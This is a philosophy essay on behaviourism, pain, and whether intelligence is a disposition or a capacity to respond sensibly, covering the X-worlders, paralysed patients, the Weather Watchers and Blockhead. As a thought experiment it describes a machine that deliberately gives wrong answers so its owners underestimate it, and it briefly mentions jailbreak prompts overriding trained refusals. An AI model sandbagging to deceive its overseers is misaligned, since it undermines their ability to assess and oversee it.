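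Stout defends behaviourism in *Behaviourism* (2003). One of his arguments is about imaginary aliens who replace human beings and imitate them, but it also bears on people who hide or feign pain. He holds that a pretence must belong to a wider way of life that is not pretence and that gives the pretence its point, so a total pretence would just be a way of life.

A man who feigns a bad back for the insurance money doesn't have to pretend to that extent, since he may be sincere about everything else. If he would drop the act once the insurers had paid, he is clearly pretending, but his dispositions differ from a sufferer's. If he would keep it up in every possible situation, even when alone and with nothing to gain, it is fair to ask what makes it an act. Most of us would answer that he feels no pain and knows it. That answer relies on thoughts and feelings he never expresses, as Putnam's story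 does when the X-worlder thinks about disgracing his family. A determined behaviourist will not accept it without an argument.

### If the X-worlders gave up their ideology

Stout also argues that the X-worlders would scream and writhe if they no longer had a reason to keep still, which is all that a behaviourist requires. A sugar cube wrapped in cellophane is still soluble, even though it won't dissolve when we drop it in water. *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* similarly argues that most behaviourists claimed only that being in pain makes some discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave, not that everybody in pain moans. An X-worlder with toothache, unlike one without, would presumably groan if he abandoned his creed.

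This is a good defence of the claim that pain always makes a difference to what someone would do. It also avoids the problem about the single convert, because it can be true that the X-worlders would groan if they changed their minds even if none of them ever does. But it doesn't define pain in terms of behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the X-worlders with paralysed people. A behaviourist can say that a paralysed man would cry out if not for a severed spinal cord or a dose of curare, and can describe those obstacles in physical terms. The X-worlders' obstacle is an effort of will that they make for ideological reasons, so a definition that allows for it has to mention other mental states, which makes it circular in the same way as in the ice-cream case.

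Another weakness of the reply is that almost anything would behave differently if we changed it enough. A steel rod would shatter when struck if we replaced the steel with glass, but that doesn't make it fragile now. The behaviourist therefore has to say that if the X-worlder lost his creed, this would reveal a disposition he had all along and not give him a new one. That is easy to say of the sugar cube, because the sugar is the same with or without its wrapper. For the X-worlder, the natural explanation is that the pain was there before and after, as the convert reported, or that some state of his brain was, and neither of those is a fact about his behaviour.

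Stout admits that behaviourism would have a real problem if someone could be in pain without being disposed to show it in any circumstances. He thinks the behaviourist should then question whether such a person is really in pain. To call a pain unbearable is to say that the sufferer can't bear it stoically, which is a fact about how he is disposed to behave. If pain just is the kind of state that becomes unbearable in its extreme forms, it may make no sense to ascribe pain to someone who could never be driven to show it. This argument seems too quick, because a pain can also be unbearable in the sense that the sufferer desperately wants it to stop and, as Putnam observed, wanting to avoid something is no more a piece of behaviour than pain is.

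### What is normal for a kind

A behaviourist might appeal instead to what is normal, and say that someone is in pain if he is in the condition that makes most members of his kind wince and groan. David Lewis, who was not a behaviourist, proposed a roughly similar theory in "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980). He imagined a madman whose pain turns his mind to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers, and who has no inclination to prevent the pain. He also imagined a Martian who reacts to pain just as we do, but whose pain is the inflation of cavities in his feet. *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* (Alward, 2004) explains why Lewis thought that neither of two leading theories could accommodate both cases. Functionalists say that being in pain is being in a state with the usual causes and effects of pain, which implies that the madman is not in pain. The other theory holds that pain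 is a particular kind of activity in the nervous system, so it cannot count the Martian as being in pain.

Lewis answered that a creature is in pain if it is in the state that plays the role of pain in the appropriate population. The madman is in the state that makes other people groan, and the Martian is in the state that makes other Martians groan. Several things help make a population appropriate: it is ours, since "pain" is our word; the creature belongs to it; the creature is not exceptional in it; and it is a natural kind, such as a species.

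If the X-worlders are human beings with strange customs, this approach can count them as being in pain, because their state makes most human beings wince. If they are a separate species, the behaviourist can't appeal to what is normal for their kind, because silence is normal among them. A functionalist has less trouble with them than with the madman, because their pain still makes them want to scream, though a stronger desire overrides this one. Putnam was already sketching a view of this sort as his own alternative. In a note to the paper, he says that the same functional organisation can show itself in almost any behaviour, depending on the circumstances.

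Behaviourists cannot simply adopt Lewis's theory. It counts the madman as being in pain because he shares an inner state with people who groan, even though he behaves nothing like them. The theory also makes his pain depend on other people. If everyone except a few madmen died, his state might cease to be pain although nothing in him had changed, unless the dead still count towards what is normal. *Is Lewis's Mixed Theory Mixed Up?* (2012) describes the theory as "widely derided" but defends a new version of it, partly because it can explain why there may sometimes be no definite answer to whether something is in pain. Some critics said that Lewis had left out how pain feels. He replied in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983) that a state's being pain and its feeling painful are the same thing, so a theory of one is a theory of the other.

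### Does the story assume what it should prove?

Putnam says of the X-worlders that "of course, they do have pains". A behaviourist thinks this is impossible and may object that Putnam has assumed what he set out to prove. Stout makes the same objection to a similar argument about zombies, imaginary beings who behave exactly as we do but have no conscious experience. He says that anyone who begins by assuming that zombies are possible has already assumed that behaviourism is false.

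Putnam concludes only that logical behaviourism is a mistake if his story isn't secretly self-contradictory. One reason to think the story is consistent is that he tells it in small steps, and at no step does losing one more sign of pain seem to remove the pain itself. This isn't decisive by itself, because pain might survive the loss of any one sign but not the loss of all of them.

The X-worlders' reason for staying silent matters more. Most of us have hidden a pain out of pride or embarrassment, and the X-worlders do the same thing for longer and with more success. The decoded brain waves would then be evidence that they were in pain, which a bare assertion is not. To resist this conclusion, a behaviourist has to say that the X-worlders' training, which had only hidden their pain, ended it once the training became perfect.

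If X-worlders would show their pain only after a change in their beliefs and desires, a definition of pain has to mention beliefs and desires. So does a definition that distinguishes people in pain from people who feign it for a reason. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't define pain, even if a behaviourist is right to doubt that anyone could be in pain with no disposition to show it under any conditions. The same may not be true of intelligence. A clever being might hide its intelligence as thoroughly as the X-worlders hide their pain, but a being with no intelligence would have to find something sensible to say in order to feign it, whereas someone feigning pain only has to groan at the right moments.

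## Can something be intelligent without being disposed to act intelligently?

Block imagines a machine whose programmers have made it believe that acting intelligently is not in its interest. Suppose it thinks its owners will work it harder if they learn what it can do. It therefore answers all their questions badly, saying "Tuesday" when they ask what seven and five make. The machine is not disposed to answer sensibly, so it isn't intelligent according to the definition Block developed from Turing's test. But it has predicted what its owners would do and chosen answers that will mislead them, which it could hardly do without thinking.

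The definition judges an answer only against the conversation so far, so a behaviourist can't reply that "Tuesday" is a sensible answer for a machine with that aim. Block accepts that cases like this one refute half of the definition, because they show that something can be intelligent without the disposition to answer sensibly, even if the disposition is still enough for intelligence.

### People who cannot respond

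A patient given enough curare can't move, though her mind stays clear. If someone asks her what seven plus five is, she may know the answer and want to give it, but she will lie still. A brain in a vat has no mouth to answer with. Block thinks these cases are less important than the perfect actors, and philosophers have only ever used them against necessary conditions. But they do rule out one behaviourist reply. A behaviourist can say that the machine would talk sense if it changed its mind about its interests, but can't say the same of the patient, because she already wants to answer.

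Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, holds that paralysis alone doesn't take away a person's dispositions, because she is still disposed to try. He says her situation is frustrating partly because her dispositions don't lead to actions. That seems true of her, but it doesn't help a behaviourist much, because an onlooker couldn't observe an attempt to speak that produces no movement.

Some real patients seem to be in this position. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman who, according to *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, was still in a vegetative state five months after a severe head injury. Patients in this state are sometimes awake but show no sign of awareness. The researchers told her to imagine playing tennis, or walking through her house, for thirty seconds at a time, and then relax. Imagining tennis raised activity in an area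 involved in planning movements, and imagining the house raised it in areas involved in navigation. *The Potential Role of fNIRS in Evaluating Levels of Consciousness* describes her results as indistinguishable from those of healthy people doing the same tasks.

Critics suggested that the words alone might have set off this activity without any awareness on her part. *Is the "Minimally Conscious State" Patient Minimally Self-Aware?* recounts the researchers' reply that the activity lasted the full thirty seconds, which is hard to explain as a reflex. In a later study of 54 patients, five could change their brain activity at will, and *Electrophysiological and Neuroimaging Studies* reports that one of the five used the two kinds of imagery to answer simple questions.

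The largest study so far, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), pooled data from six centres on 353 adults with disorders of consciousness. Staff looked for visible responses using a standard bedside scale. Within a week of that examination, they also gave each patient commands such as "imagine opening and closing your hand" while recording brain activity with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, EEG, which picks up electrical signals at the scalp, or both. Of the 241 patients who followed no command visibly, 60 (25 per cent) followed one covertly. Of the 112 who did respond visibly, only 43 (38 per cent) passed the brain test. The brain test evidently misses many people who understand, perhaps because it requires minutes of sustained attention. The 25 per cent is not an estimate for all such patients, since the centres did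 not recruit at random and their individual rates ranged from 2 to 45 per cent.

The test can also produce false positives. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, rebuilt ten published EEG analyses and ran them on recordings from hospital patients who had received no study command. Seven of the analyses each classed at most 6.9 per cent of these patients as positive, but the other three classed between 14 and 23 per cent as positive. For one of the three, a corrected calculation cut the rate among new patients from 22.9 to 0.8 per cent. Some published positive EEG results may therefore be false. This doesn't affect the functional MRI results, and one sound counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what is necessary for intelligence. The patient who answered questions is the best candidate,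 because stray brain activity would not keep producing answers that fitted the questions.

To follow such a command, a patient has to understand it, remember it and keep her mind on it, which is enough for thought in Block's sense. A behaviourist who says that she does respond, and that the scanner merely makes her response visible, is counting brain activity as behaviour, as he would have to do with the waves that revealed pain in Putnam's X-worlders. In a few cases he has the better reply that the patient did behave. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* describes people who move when asked, but too slightly for an examiner to notice.

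### The Weather Watchers

In all these cases, something prevents an intelligent being from giving the answers it otherwise would. Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) contains an example with no such obstacle. His Weather Watchers live rooted to the surface of their planet and are deeply interested in its weather. They have sensations, thoughts and hopes, but they are constitutionally incapable of doing anything. They have never had limbs or voices, and they aren't disposed to behave in any way.

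Strawson was arguing against the theory that to want something is to be disposed to act to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) calls this the most widely held theory of desire. A Weather Watcher who wants the sun to come out is not disposed to do anything about it. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks this example succeeds against the theory. In Milligan's more ordinary case, I may want a friend's theory about a distant planet to be true, purely for her sake, though I know I can't make it true. Defenders of the dispositional theory can answer that such attitudes are only wishes, not real desires.

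That answer doesn't help a behaviourist about intelligence. Suppose a Weather Watcher has noticed that rain usually follows a red dawn, and on seeing a red dawn concludes that rain is coming. Even if it can only wish for rain and not want it, it has drawn a conclusion from evidence, and drawing conclusions is a central case of reasoning.

A behaviourist will ask what makes it true that these rooted things are thinking about rain, or about anything. Strawson's defender has to point to what goes on inside them, and a behaviourist denies that this could settle the matter. So the example won't convince someone who is already sure that a thing that could never act has no thoughts. For everyone else, the real patients make the example easier to accept. If a woman can follow an instruction while lying motionless, it is hard to see why she must once have been able to move in order to think now.

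### From dispositions to capacities

Block's repair is to change one word. Intelligence becomes the capacity, rather than the disposition, to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He explains the difference with two lists of conditionals. In the lists, i stands for an input, such as a question together with the conversation that led up to it, o for an output, and s for an internal state. To a first approximation, a disposition consists in the truth of a list like this:

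- If i₁ occurs, the system emits o₁.
- If i₂ occurs, the system emits o₂.
- And so on.

A capacity adds an internal state to each line:

- If s₁ and i₁ both occur, the system emits o₁.
- If s₂ and i₂ both occur, the system emits o₂.
- And so on.

Suppose i₁ is the question "What do seven and five make?" and o₁ is the answer "twelve". The first line of the first list is false of the patient with curare in her blood, because she can be asked the question and not answer. The first line of the second list is true of her if s₁ includes having working muscles, since she would then say "twelve". We have to read each line as a claim about what would happen if the conditions were met. If it meant only that the conditions are never met without the output, it would be true of any stone, because a stone never meets them.

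For the same reason, the brain in the vat has the capacity if s₁ includes a connection to working ears and a working mouth. The machine that talks nonsense has it too, because it would answer sensibly if it believed that doing so was in its interest. The capacity version also handles everyday cases. A sleeping mathematician isn't disposed to answer questions about algebra, but she is still intelligent, and she would answer if she were awake. For a simpler system, the only condition might be that its fuses are intact.

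Milligan's discussion of Strawson shows why the change of word matters. If any change of mind can trigger a disposition, then Gandhi had a disposition to commit mass murder, since he would have tried to do it if he had come to think it desirable. Milligan finds this absurd, because we could then no longer use dispositions to distinguish people's characters. He concludes that the triggers of a disposition cannot include changes in what someone thinks desirable, or in what he thinks would bring it about. By this rule, Block's machine is at most disposed to acquire a disposition to answer sensibly. Milligan reports that some of Strawson's critics, including Michael Smith, have dismissed this distinction as a quibble. But Gandhi surely had the capacity to kill people, though he never wished to use it. When we say what someone is able to do, we set aside whether he wants to do it, and Block's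 repair treats the machine in the same way.

### Which internal states may the definition mention?

Block calls his account of capacities "very sketchy" and offers the second list as a first attempt. Taken literally, the list counts too many things as having the capacity, because it allows a different internal state for each question. A man who knows no geography would name the capital of Mongolia if he had just memorised that one name, and for every other question there is presumably some state of his brain in which he would answer correctly. A behaviourist can exclude him by requiring the same set of conditions for all the questions. The mathematician can deal with whatever anyone says to her if she is awake, willing and able to speak, but a parrot that meets the same conditions cannot.

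This restriction is not enough, because a shop-window dummy would also deal with every question if someone installed and connected a living brain in its head. Capacities need a limit similar to the one Strawson puts on dispositions, which excludes the dummy. Under this limit, the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition may not include turning that thing into an agent. Milligan gives the example that he is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*, but a heap of his body's chemicals is not, even though it would applaud if someone arranged it as he is arranged.

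Block makes the same point against a simpler analysis, which says that something has a capacity to do a thing if it possibly does it. In some possible world, surgeons have given Jimmy Carter a womb and everything that goes with it, so in some sense it is possible that he bears a child. But he doesn't have the capacity to bear children, only the possibility of having had it. Block thinks that when we credit someone with a capacity, we say something rather vague about the sort of internal and external conditions in which he would do the thing, and this probably doesn't commit us to an endless list of conditionals.

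The vagueness matters here, though it is harmless in much ordinary language. Waking the mathematician lets her use a capacity she already has, whereas putting a brain into the dummy gives it a new one. A stroke patient who would speak again after two years of therapy falls somewhere between these cases. The natural way to draw the line is to allow conditions that let existing intelligence produce sensible answers, and to exclude conditions that create that intelligence. But a definition of intelligence that drew the line this way would be circular, because it would rely on the concept it is meant to define.

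A behaviourist also has to describe the permitted states in acceptable terms. If s₁ is the belief that acting intelligently would be beneficial, the definition of intelligence refers to a belief. Block replies that physiological or functional descriptions will do instead. For the machine, the definition could refer to whatever state of its circuits would give it that belief. This removes the word "belief", but we would still identify the right state by asking which one would give the machine the belief. A general definition also can't refer to circuits or nerve cells, because it has to cover people, Martians and machines. At best it can require each intelligent thing to have some internal conditions, of a kind suitable for it, under which it would answer sensibly, so the definition depends mostly on what counts as suitable.

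A similar problem arises for large language models, which may succeed or fail at a task depending on how a user words it. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Like Block, they separate what a system can do from what it does. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may comply when a user finds the right "jailbreak" prompt, and in their view the prompt changes the model's performance but not its capabilities. They also think that reliable success under some conditions or other is not enough for a capability, because the model might succeed by coincidence. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever he asks, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the correct answer is no evidence that the model can add, because the instruction supplied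 it, much as learning one name by heart supplies an answer for the man who knows no geography.

### Do the Weather Watchers have the capacity?

Block wrote thirteen years before Strawson's book appeared, and his repair fits the Weather Watchers less well than the cases he had in mind. A woman paralysed by curare has everything she needs for speech except control of her muscles, and if the drug wears off, she will talk. A Weather Watcher has no muscles, no nerves to control them and nothing that turns thoughts into words. It may not even have a language. To get it to answer a question about the weather, we would have to build all of this and connect it to its thoughts in the right way. That comes close to turning it into an agent, which Strawson's limit rules out.

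A behaviourist could relax the limit and say that the new equipment would only translate thoughts that were already there. This reasonably distinguishes a Weather Watcher from a shop-window dummy, but it explains the Weather Watcher's capacity to answer by its thoughts, when the behaviourist wanted to explain its thoughts by its capacity to answer. If he keeps the limit, the Weather Watchers are intelligent without the capacity, so the repaired condition isn't necessary either. He can still deny that they think. If he accepts that they do, he should follow Turing and claim only that sensible answers are sufficient for thinking.

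### Masks and finks

Perhaps the behaviourist should not have given up dispositions. Philosophers call a disposition "finkish" if the event that ought to trigger it would remove it first. The fragility of the glass that a sorcerer stood ready to toughen is finkish. A disposition is "masked" if it remains but something prevents its usual result. In Schlosser's example, a sorcerer leaves the glass as it is but would cover it with a protective coating. In both cases the glass is fragile, although it would not break if struck.

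The cases against the disposition version look similar. Curare seems to mask a person's disposition to answer sensibly, and the machine's belief about its interests may mask one from within. A student whose mind goes blank whenever an examiner speaks to her may have a finkish disposition. If so, the paralysed person, the machine and the student are all disposed to answer sensibly even though none of them would, and these cases don't refute the original definition.

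Schlosser objects that the same strategy, when applied to belief, leaves out how beliefs and desires work together. This objection seems weaker when the strategy is applied to intelligence, because wanting to display one's intelligence isn't part of being intelligent.

Even so, the strategy has as serious a drawback as Block's. Neither the glass that the sorcerer will always protect nor a steel cup of the same shape would break if struck, and only the glass is fragile, because of the material it is made of. Similarly, the machine that talks nonsense might give exactly the same answers as a machine that is unable to answer sensibly. If only the first has a masked disposition to answer sensibly, something must distinguish them. It could be what the first would say if its beliefs were different, but that brings back the list with internal states in it. Or it could be how the first machine is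 built, which is no more a fact about its behaviour than the molecular structure of glass is a fact about breaking. The Weather Watchers also remain a problem, since they have no disposition to speak that could be masked.

### Is the repaired view still behaviourism?

Block expects some readers to object that no genuine behaviourist could mention internal states. He suggests in a note that mentioning them may be only a slight departure from behaviourism, because a proper account of capacities might describe these states so vaguely that it keeps its behaviourist flavour. Ryle also included capacities among the things we consider when we judge whether a performance was intelligent.

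A better reason to count the repaired view as behaviourist is that it uses internal states to specify when sensible answers would come out, without specifying how the system produces them, so it still conflicts with psychologism. The weak point is the distinction between releasing an intelligence and supplying one, which may be impossible to draw without looking at how the system works.

Block doesn't need to settle whether the repair concedes more than a behaviourist should. If it does, he says, "so much the better for my purposes", because he aims to show that even the capacity to answer sensibly is not enough for intelligence.

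## Could an unintelligent being pretend perfectly to be intelligent?

To refute the claim that sensible answers are sufficient for intelligence, a critic needs a being that answers everything sensibly but has no thoughts. The machine that answers "Tuesday" doesn't meet this need, because it has thoughts and hides them. For pain, critics of behaviourism have imagined both people who always hide it and people who always feign it. Block argues that nobody could feign intelligence in the same way. He considers this a moderately serious gap in the case against behaviourism, because behaviourists have mostly tried to say what is sufficient for a mental state.

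### The missing mixture

His argument compares mixtures of mental states that might lead to the same behaviour:

1. What a person is disposed to do depends on all her mental states together, so different mixtures can produce the same dispositions.
2. People usually groan and limp because of [pain + ordinary preferences].
3. [No pain + an overwhelming desire to seem in pain] would produce the same groans and limps, so a disposition to groan and limp is not sufficient for pain.
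4. People usually give sensible answers because of [intelligence + ordinary preferences].
5. To copy step 3, a critic would need [no intelligence + an overwhelming desire to seem intelligent] to produce the same answers.
6. It seems that it could not, because anything able to find a sensible reply to whatever anyone said would have to be intelligent. No other mixture that leaves out intelligence looks more promising.
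7. The objection that works for pain therefore doesn't show that a disposition to answer sensibly is insufficient for intelligence.

Block thinks the same holds if we replace the disposition with a capacity.

The desire in step 3 has to be overwhelming because a pretender with a weaker one could be made to drop the act. Cameron (2013), in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, imagines a woman in a pub who lies about having bought the last round. She might confess under torture, or if someone persuaded her that her health and happiness depended on complete honesty, unless she gave infinite weight to keeping her secret. Similarly, a man who feigns a bad back for the insurance money would stop if the consequences of continuing were bad enough, but a man whose desire to seem in pain outweighed everything else never would.

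A desire to pretend, however strong, helps less with faking intelligence than with faking pain. A man who wants above all else to seem in pain already knows how to groan and only has to keep doing it, but one who wants to say something sensible about the causes of the First World War still has to think of something to say.

The mixture in step 5 is also impossible for a simpler reason. To want to seem intelligent, a being must have some idea of how it strikes other people, and to act on that wish it must choose means to an end. It therefore already has thought or reason in Block's sense. But this doesn't help the behaviourist much, because pretending requires thought even when the answers are so bad that nobody is fooled. For behaviour to be sufficient for intelligence, giving sensible answers must itself require thought, whatever the motive for giving them.

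### Colds, Italian and kindness

The natural suggestion is that working out what would be sensible to say is itself reasoning, whether the aim is to inform people or to impress them. More generally, a state resists perfect pretence when keeping up the pretence would exercise that state.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, illustrates the difference by comparing having a cold with being fluent in Italian. If Victoria says that her friend Peter is only faking a cold to get out of school, she may well be right, because Peter can cough and stay in bed without having the germ. But suppose you have talked for an hour in perfect Italian with her friend Pietro, and she says that he is only faking his fluency to get a scholarship open only to Italians. Her claim is silly, because there is no "germ" of fluency that Pietro could lack. As Shieber puts it, "the symptoms are the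 fluency". He thinks that philosophers who reject Turing's test treat intelligence like a cold, while those who accept it treat intelligence like fluency.

Pretending to be able to multiply is like pretending to speak Italian. To pretend perfectly, someone has to give the right product for any two numbers, and if he does this by working the products out, he can multiply. An actor playing a mathematician doesn't have to do this, because the script fixes the numbers in advance. Pretending to be in pain is like pretending to have a cold, because someone can groan without being in pain.

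Kindness can be faked only in part. Imagine a man who cares only about his reputation for kindness. He visits the sick, remembers what his neighbours are worried about, and gives away money even when he expects nobody to find out, in case somebody does. He can't fake his skill at noticing what other people need, because he uses it all day, but he can fake concern for them. Most of us would stop calling him kind if we learned his motive, even if we were sure he would never act differently.

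Intelligence seems closer to arithmetic than to kindness, because having thought or reason doesn't require any particular motive. A man who solves a problem out of vanity has still solved it. This supports step 6, though the comparison with Italian doesn't prove it. Fluency in Italian is by definition an ability to perform, but the behaviourist and his critics disagree about whether intelligence is only that. Shieber lists several things philosophers have taken to be the missing germ, including intentionality (the property of being about something) for John Searle and "richness of information processing" for Block.

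Victoria could also be right about Pietro for an ordinary reason. He might be wearing an earpiece through which a friend from Bologna dictates everything he says. An hour of perfect Italian would then draw on the friend's fluency, not Pietro's.

### Whose intelligence is it?

A two-way radio is the clearest case of borrowed intelligence. If you talk to an intelligent person over one, sensible replies come out of it, but nobody thinks the radio is intelligent. Block says it doesn't even have the capacity to reply sensibly, because your question has to reach the person at the other end, who thinks up the answer. The radio would answer sensibly if somebody were on the line, but only because that person would supply intelligence the radio lacks, just as a living brain would if someone put it into the shop-window dummy.

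Block's second example is a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. He plays black against the first and white against the second. He waits for the first grandmaster to move, plays the same move against the second, and brings the second grandmaster's reply back to the first board, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Jones can't beat both, since a win on one board means a loss on the other, but anyone who watched a single board would think he was a very strong player. He learned the trick from a comic book. The philosopher Georges Rey told Block that the story is true.

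Jones lacks the capacity to play grandmaster chess. If one of his two grandmaster opponents went home, he would have to choose his own moves against the other. Jones can think, so he isn't a counterexample to the behavioural account of intelligence, but his case shows that we already allow for borrowed performances in ordinary life. When we discover his method, we withdraw our praise for his chess and don't feel that anyone has changed the meaning of "good at chess". A behaviourist can explain this by how Jones would play against one grandmaster alone, without looking inside his head.

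That explanation doesn't work for Block's next example, in which a person who understands only English memorises replies in Chinese. He has learned enough of them to respond to anything a Chinese speaker might say to him in an hour. Other people wrote the replies, but they don't receive the questions. Unlike the radio and Jones, he has the capacity himself. Block says that someone of very low intelligence with a photographic memory could use the same method to hold a brilliant philosophical conversation, if brilliant philosophers had written his lines. He compares this person to the mnemonist whom the Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied.

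A man with almost no intelligence wants to seem brilliant and succeeds, which looks like the mixture ruled out in step 6. Block replies in a note that "intelligence" has changed its meaning. The man has little intelligence in the sense in which some people have more than others. But if he wants to impress people and thinks he can do so by memorising lines, he has at least a little thought or reason, which is all the definition is about. He answers sensibly and is intelligent in this second sense, so he is not a counterexample.

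The reply is correct, but it should worry a behaviourist. We can tell that the memoriser thinks from his wish and his plan for satisfying it, and we could tell this even if he had learned his lines badly. He may be thinking about lunch while his Chinese replies are about the Tang dynasty. He is intelligent and has the capacity to answer sensibly, but his intelligence doesn't seem to consist in that capacity. His case also weakens the suggestion that sensible answers must exercise the speaker's reason, because a speaker can instead look up an answer that somebody else worked out, which takes only recognition and memory.

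### A body run from Mars

In 1983 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body with no brain. As Cameron describes the example, radio links connect the body's nerves to a computer on Mars. Highly intelligent Martians have given the computer a huge stock of conditionals that specify what a typical human would do given any history and any present stimulation. So The Body, as Peacocke calls it, behaves just as a person would in every situation, but Peacocke thought that it has no beliefs or desires and is "just a Martian marionette". Cameron doubts that many kinds of stimulation have a typical human response, so she has the Martians invent a definite character for The Body instead.

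Without its link to Mars, The Body couldn't respond to anything, so it has no more capacity of its own than the radio. The better candidate is The Body together with the computer. Daniel Dennett accepts this candidate in a reply that Cameron quotes. If the computer controls only this body, Dennett says, there is a person who keeps his silicon brain in an unusual place. If it controls several bodies and coordinates them, the program on Mars is the thinker and the bodies are its puppets.

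Cameron, who also thinks that The Body is a thinker, objects that Dennett ignores what bothered Peacocke. Peacocke accepted that a brain could think while connected to its body by radio. He complained that no states of The Body and the computer are related to one another as we take beliefs, experiences and memories to be.

Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, considers Peacocke's verdict debatable and argues that the Martians and the distance are misleading details. Shrinking the computer to the size of a human brain and putting it inside The Body ought not to change what we think about The Body's mental life. He adds that if it mattered whether the controllers could think, we could not tell whether The Body was a mere puppet without first knowing whether the Martians were thinkers or were themselves the puppets of Venusians, who might in turn be the puppets of Plutonians.

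Byrne seems right about this. The word "marionette" suggests that someone is pulling the strings, and if the Martians watched The Body's surroundings and chose each of its movements, the intelligence would be theirs. But in Peacocke's story they have only built and programmed a computer. Once it is inside The Body's skull, nobody is thinking on The Body's behalf, and the question is whether a thing could behave exactly as we do because of a stock of stored conditionals, and have no thoughts at all. The argument about pretence can't settle that, since the computer has no desire to seem intelligent.

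### When a thing is built to look like us

The Martians designed the computer to make The Body behave like a human being, which may be a reason to distrust its behaviour. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, develop this thought into an argument about consciousness that begins with mimicry in nature. Viceroy butterflies look like monarch butterflies, which are poisonous, because predators that have learned to avoid monarchs also avoid viceroys. In general, a mimic has a visible trait that resembles a trait of its model. The model's trait normally indicates a further feature, such as poison. The mimic has its trait because of how some receiver, such as a predator, reacts to the resemblance, not because it has the further feature.

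A toy that plays the word "hello" when a child switches it on fits this description. People who say hello usually intend to greet someone. The toy has no such intention, and makes the sound because its designers expected children to hear it as a greeting. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If something is a mimic, its resemblance to the model is not normally enough reason to infer that it has the further feature.
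2. Many AI systems are mimics of conscious beings.
3. We therefore cannot infer that these systems are conscious from features that would indicate consciousness in human beings.

Schwitzgebel and Pober base the second premise partly on how developers train large language models. The first stage of training reinforces patterns that match human text and suppresses those that don't. If that text had been different, the model's output would have been different too, even if the world had been the same. They accept that later stages may reward a model for correct answers or for success at a task, and that a model trained this way is no longer a pure mimic.

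The conclusion is about what we may infer, and it leaves open whether any of these systems is conscious. A mimic can have the feature it appears to have, as a viceroy may turn out to be poisonous to some predators. If there are many forged banknotes in a town, a shopkeeper has less reason to trust the look of a note, but the note may still be genuine, and the forgeries haven't changed what makes a banknote genuine. Schwitzgebel and Pober similarly say that a thing's history affects what we are justified in believing about its consciousness, but they take no position on whether that history also affects the consciousness itself.

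A behaviourist about intelligence can therefore accept a version of the argument, that we should be careful about inferring a general capacity from a small sample of behaviour. ELIZA's stock replies were chosen for their effect on the user, so a pleasant ten-minute conversation with the program was poor evidence that it could answer any remark sensibly. But the behavioural account says that having the capacity is sufficient for intelligence, and weak evidence that a system has the capacity is no objection to that claim.

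It is harder to use mimicry against the capacity as a whole. Schwitzgebel and Pober point out that mimicry requires a gap between the visible trait and the feature it indicates. If you hold up three fingers and I do the same, I have only copied you. But if three fingers are the sign of a club, and I hold mine up to get past the doorkeeper, I have mimicked you, because I am relying on him to take the sign as evidence of a membership I don't have. According to the behaviourist, a machine that could answer everything sensibly would have become intelligent by copying us, and there would be no further feature for it to lack. Anyone who replies that it merely mimics intelligence has assumed that intelligence is something beyond the capacity, which is what they were supposed to prove.

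Schwitzgebel and Pober also allow that a demanding audience can force a mimic to acquire the feature it mimics. For example, the obvious way to behave reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. They say a mimic could fool a godlike receiver only by actually acquiring the feature. This resembles Block's claim that nobody could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being so. But a godlike receiver could presumably look inside the mimic, not just talk to it, so it doesn't follow that perfect behaviour would be enough for intelligence. The point about memory concerns what evolution or a sensible engineer would probably produce, whereas a definition of intelligence has to hold for unlikely things too.

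### Pretenders without minds

Block writes that any system "that good at pretending to be intelligent would have to be intelligent". If "pretending" has its usual meaning, this is hard to deny, because a pretender wants to create an impression and acts in order to create it. A creature with sensations but no thoughts, if such a creature exists, couldn't pretend in this sense, and its answers wouldn't come from its sensations. So step 6 seems true of every being whose answers come from its mental states.

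The fact that every pretender thinks doesn't show that sensible answers are sufficient for intelligence. The claim that they are sufficient applies to anything that could give them, including things with no mental states. Similarly, nobody can lie while fast asleep, since lying requires an intention to deceive, but people who talk in their sleep can still say false things.

Block recognises that his lookup-table machine is not a perfect actor in the strict sense, because it has no mental states and so no mixture of them. He calls it an extension of the perfect-pretender examples and puts "pretends" in quotation marks. We can arrive at such a machine by starting with the man who memorised Chinese replies and removing his wish to impress, his plan and everything else that made him a thinker, leaving only the stored replies and a mechanical way of finding the right one.

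## Does a machine that looks up every answer refute the account?

In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out a drawback of Turing's definition of thinking. They wrote that one could in principle build a machine that stored an "arbitrarily chosen" response to everything anyone might put to it. They thought this machine would satisfy Turing's definition but not our usual idea of thinking. They concluded that a definition of thinking must take into account how a machine arrives at its responses, which is close to what Block later called psychologism. *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber 2006) quotes their passage as apparently the first sketch of the objection. Block worked the idea out in detail in 1981, Stephen White discovered it independently a year later, and by 1993 the machine was called "Blockhead".

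### A list of conversations

Block supposes that the test lasts an hour. A keyboard has a limited number of keys, and a typist can press only so many in an hour, so the number of strings of sentences anyone could type in that time is finite. Most of these strings make no sense as conversations, but in some, everything the second party says is a reasonable contribution, whatever the first party says. Block calls these "sensible strings". He interprets "sensible" generously, so a nonsensical reply to "Let's see you talk nonsense" counts as sensible.

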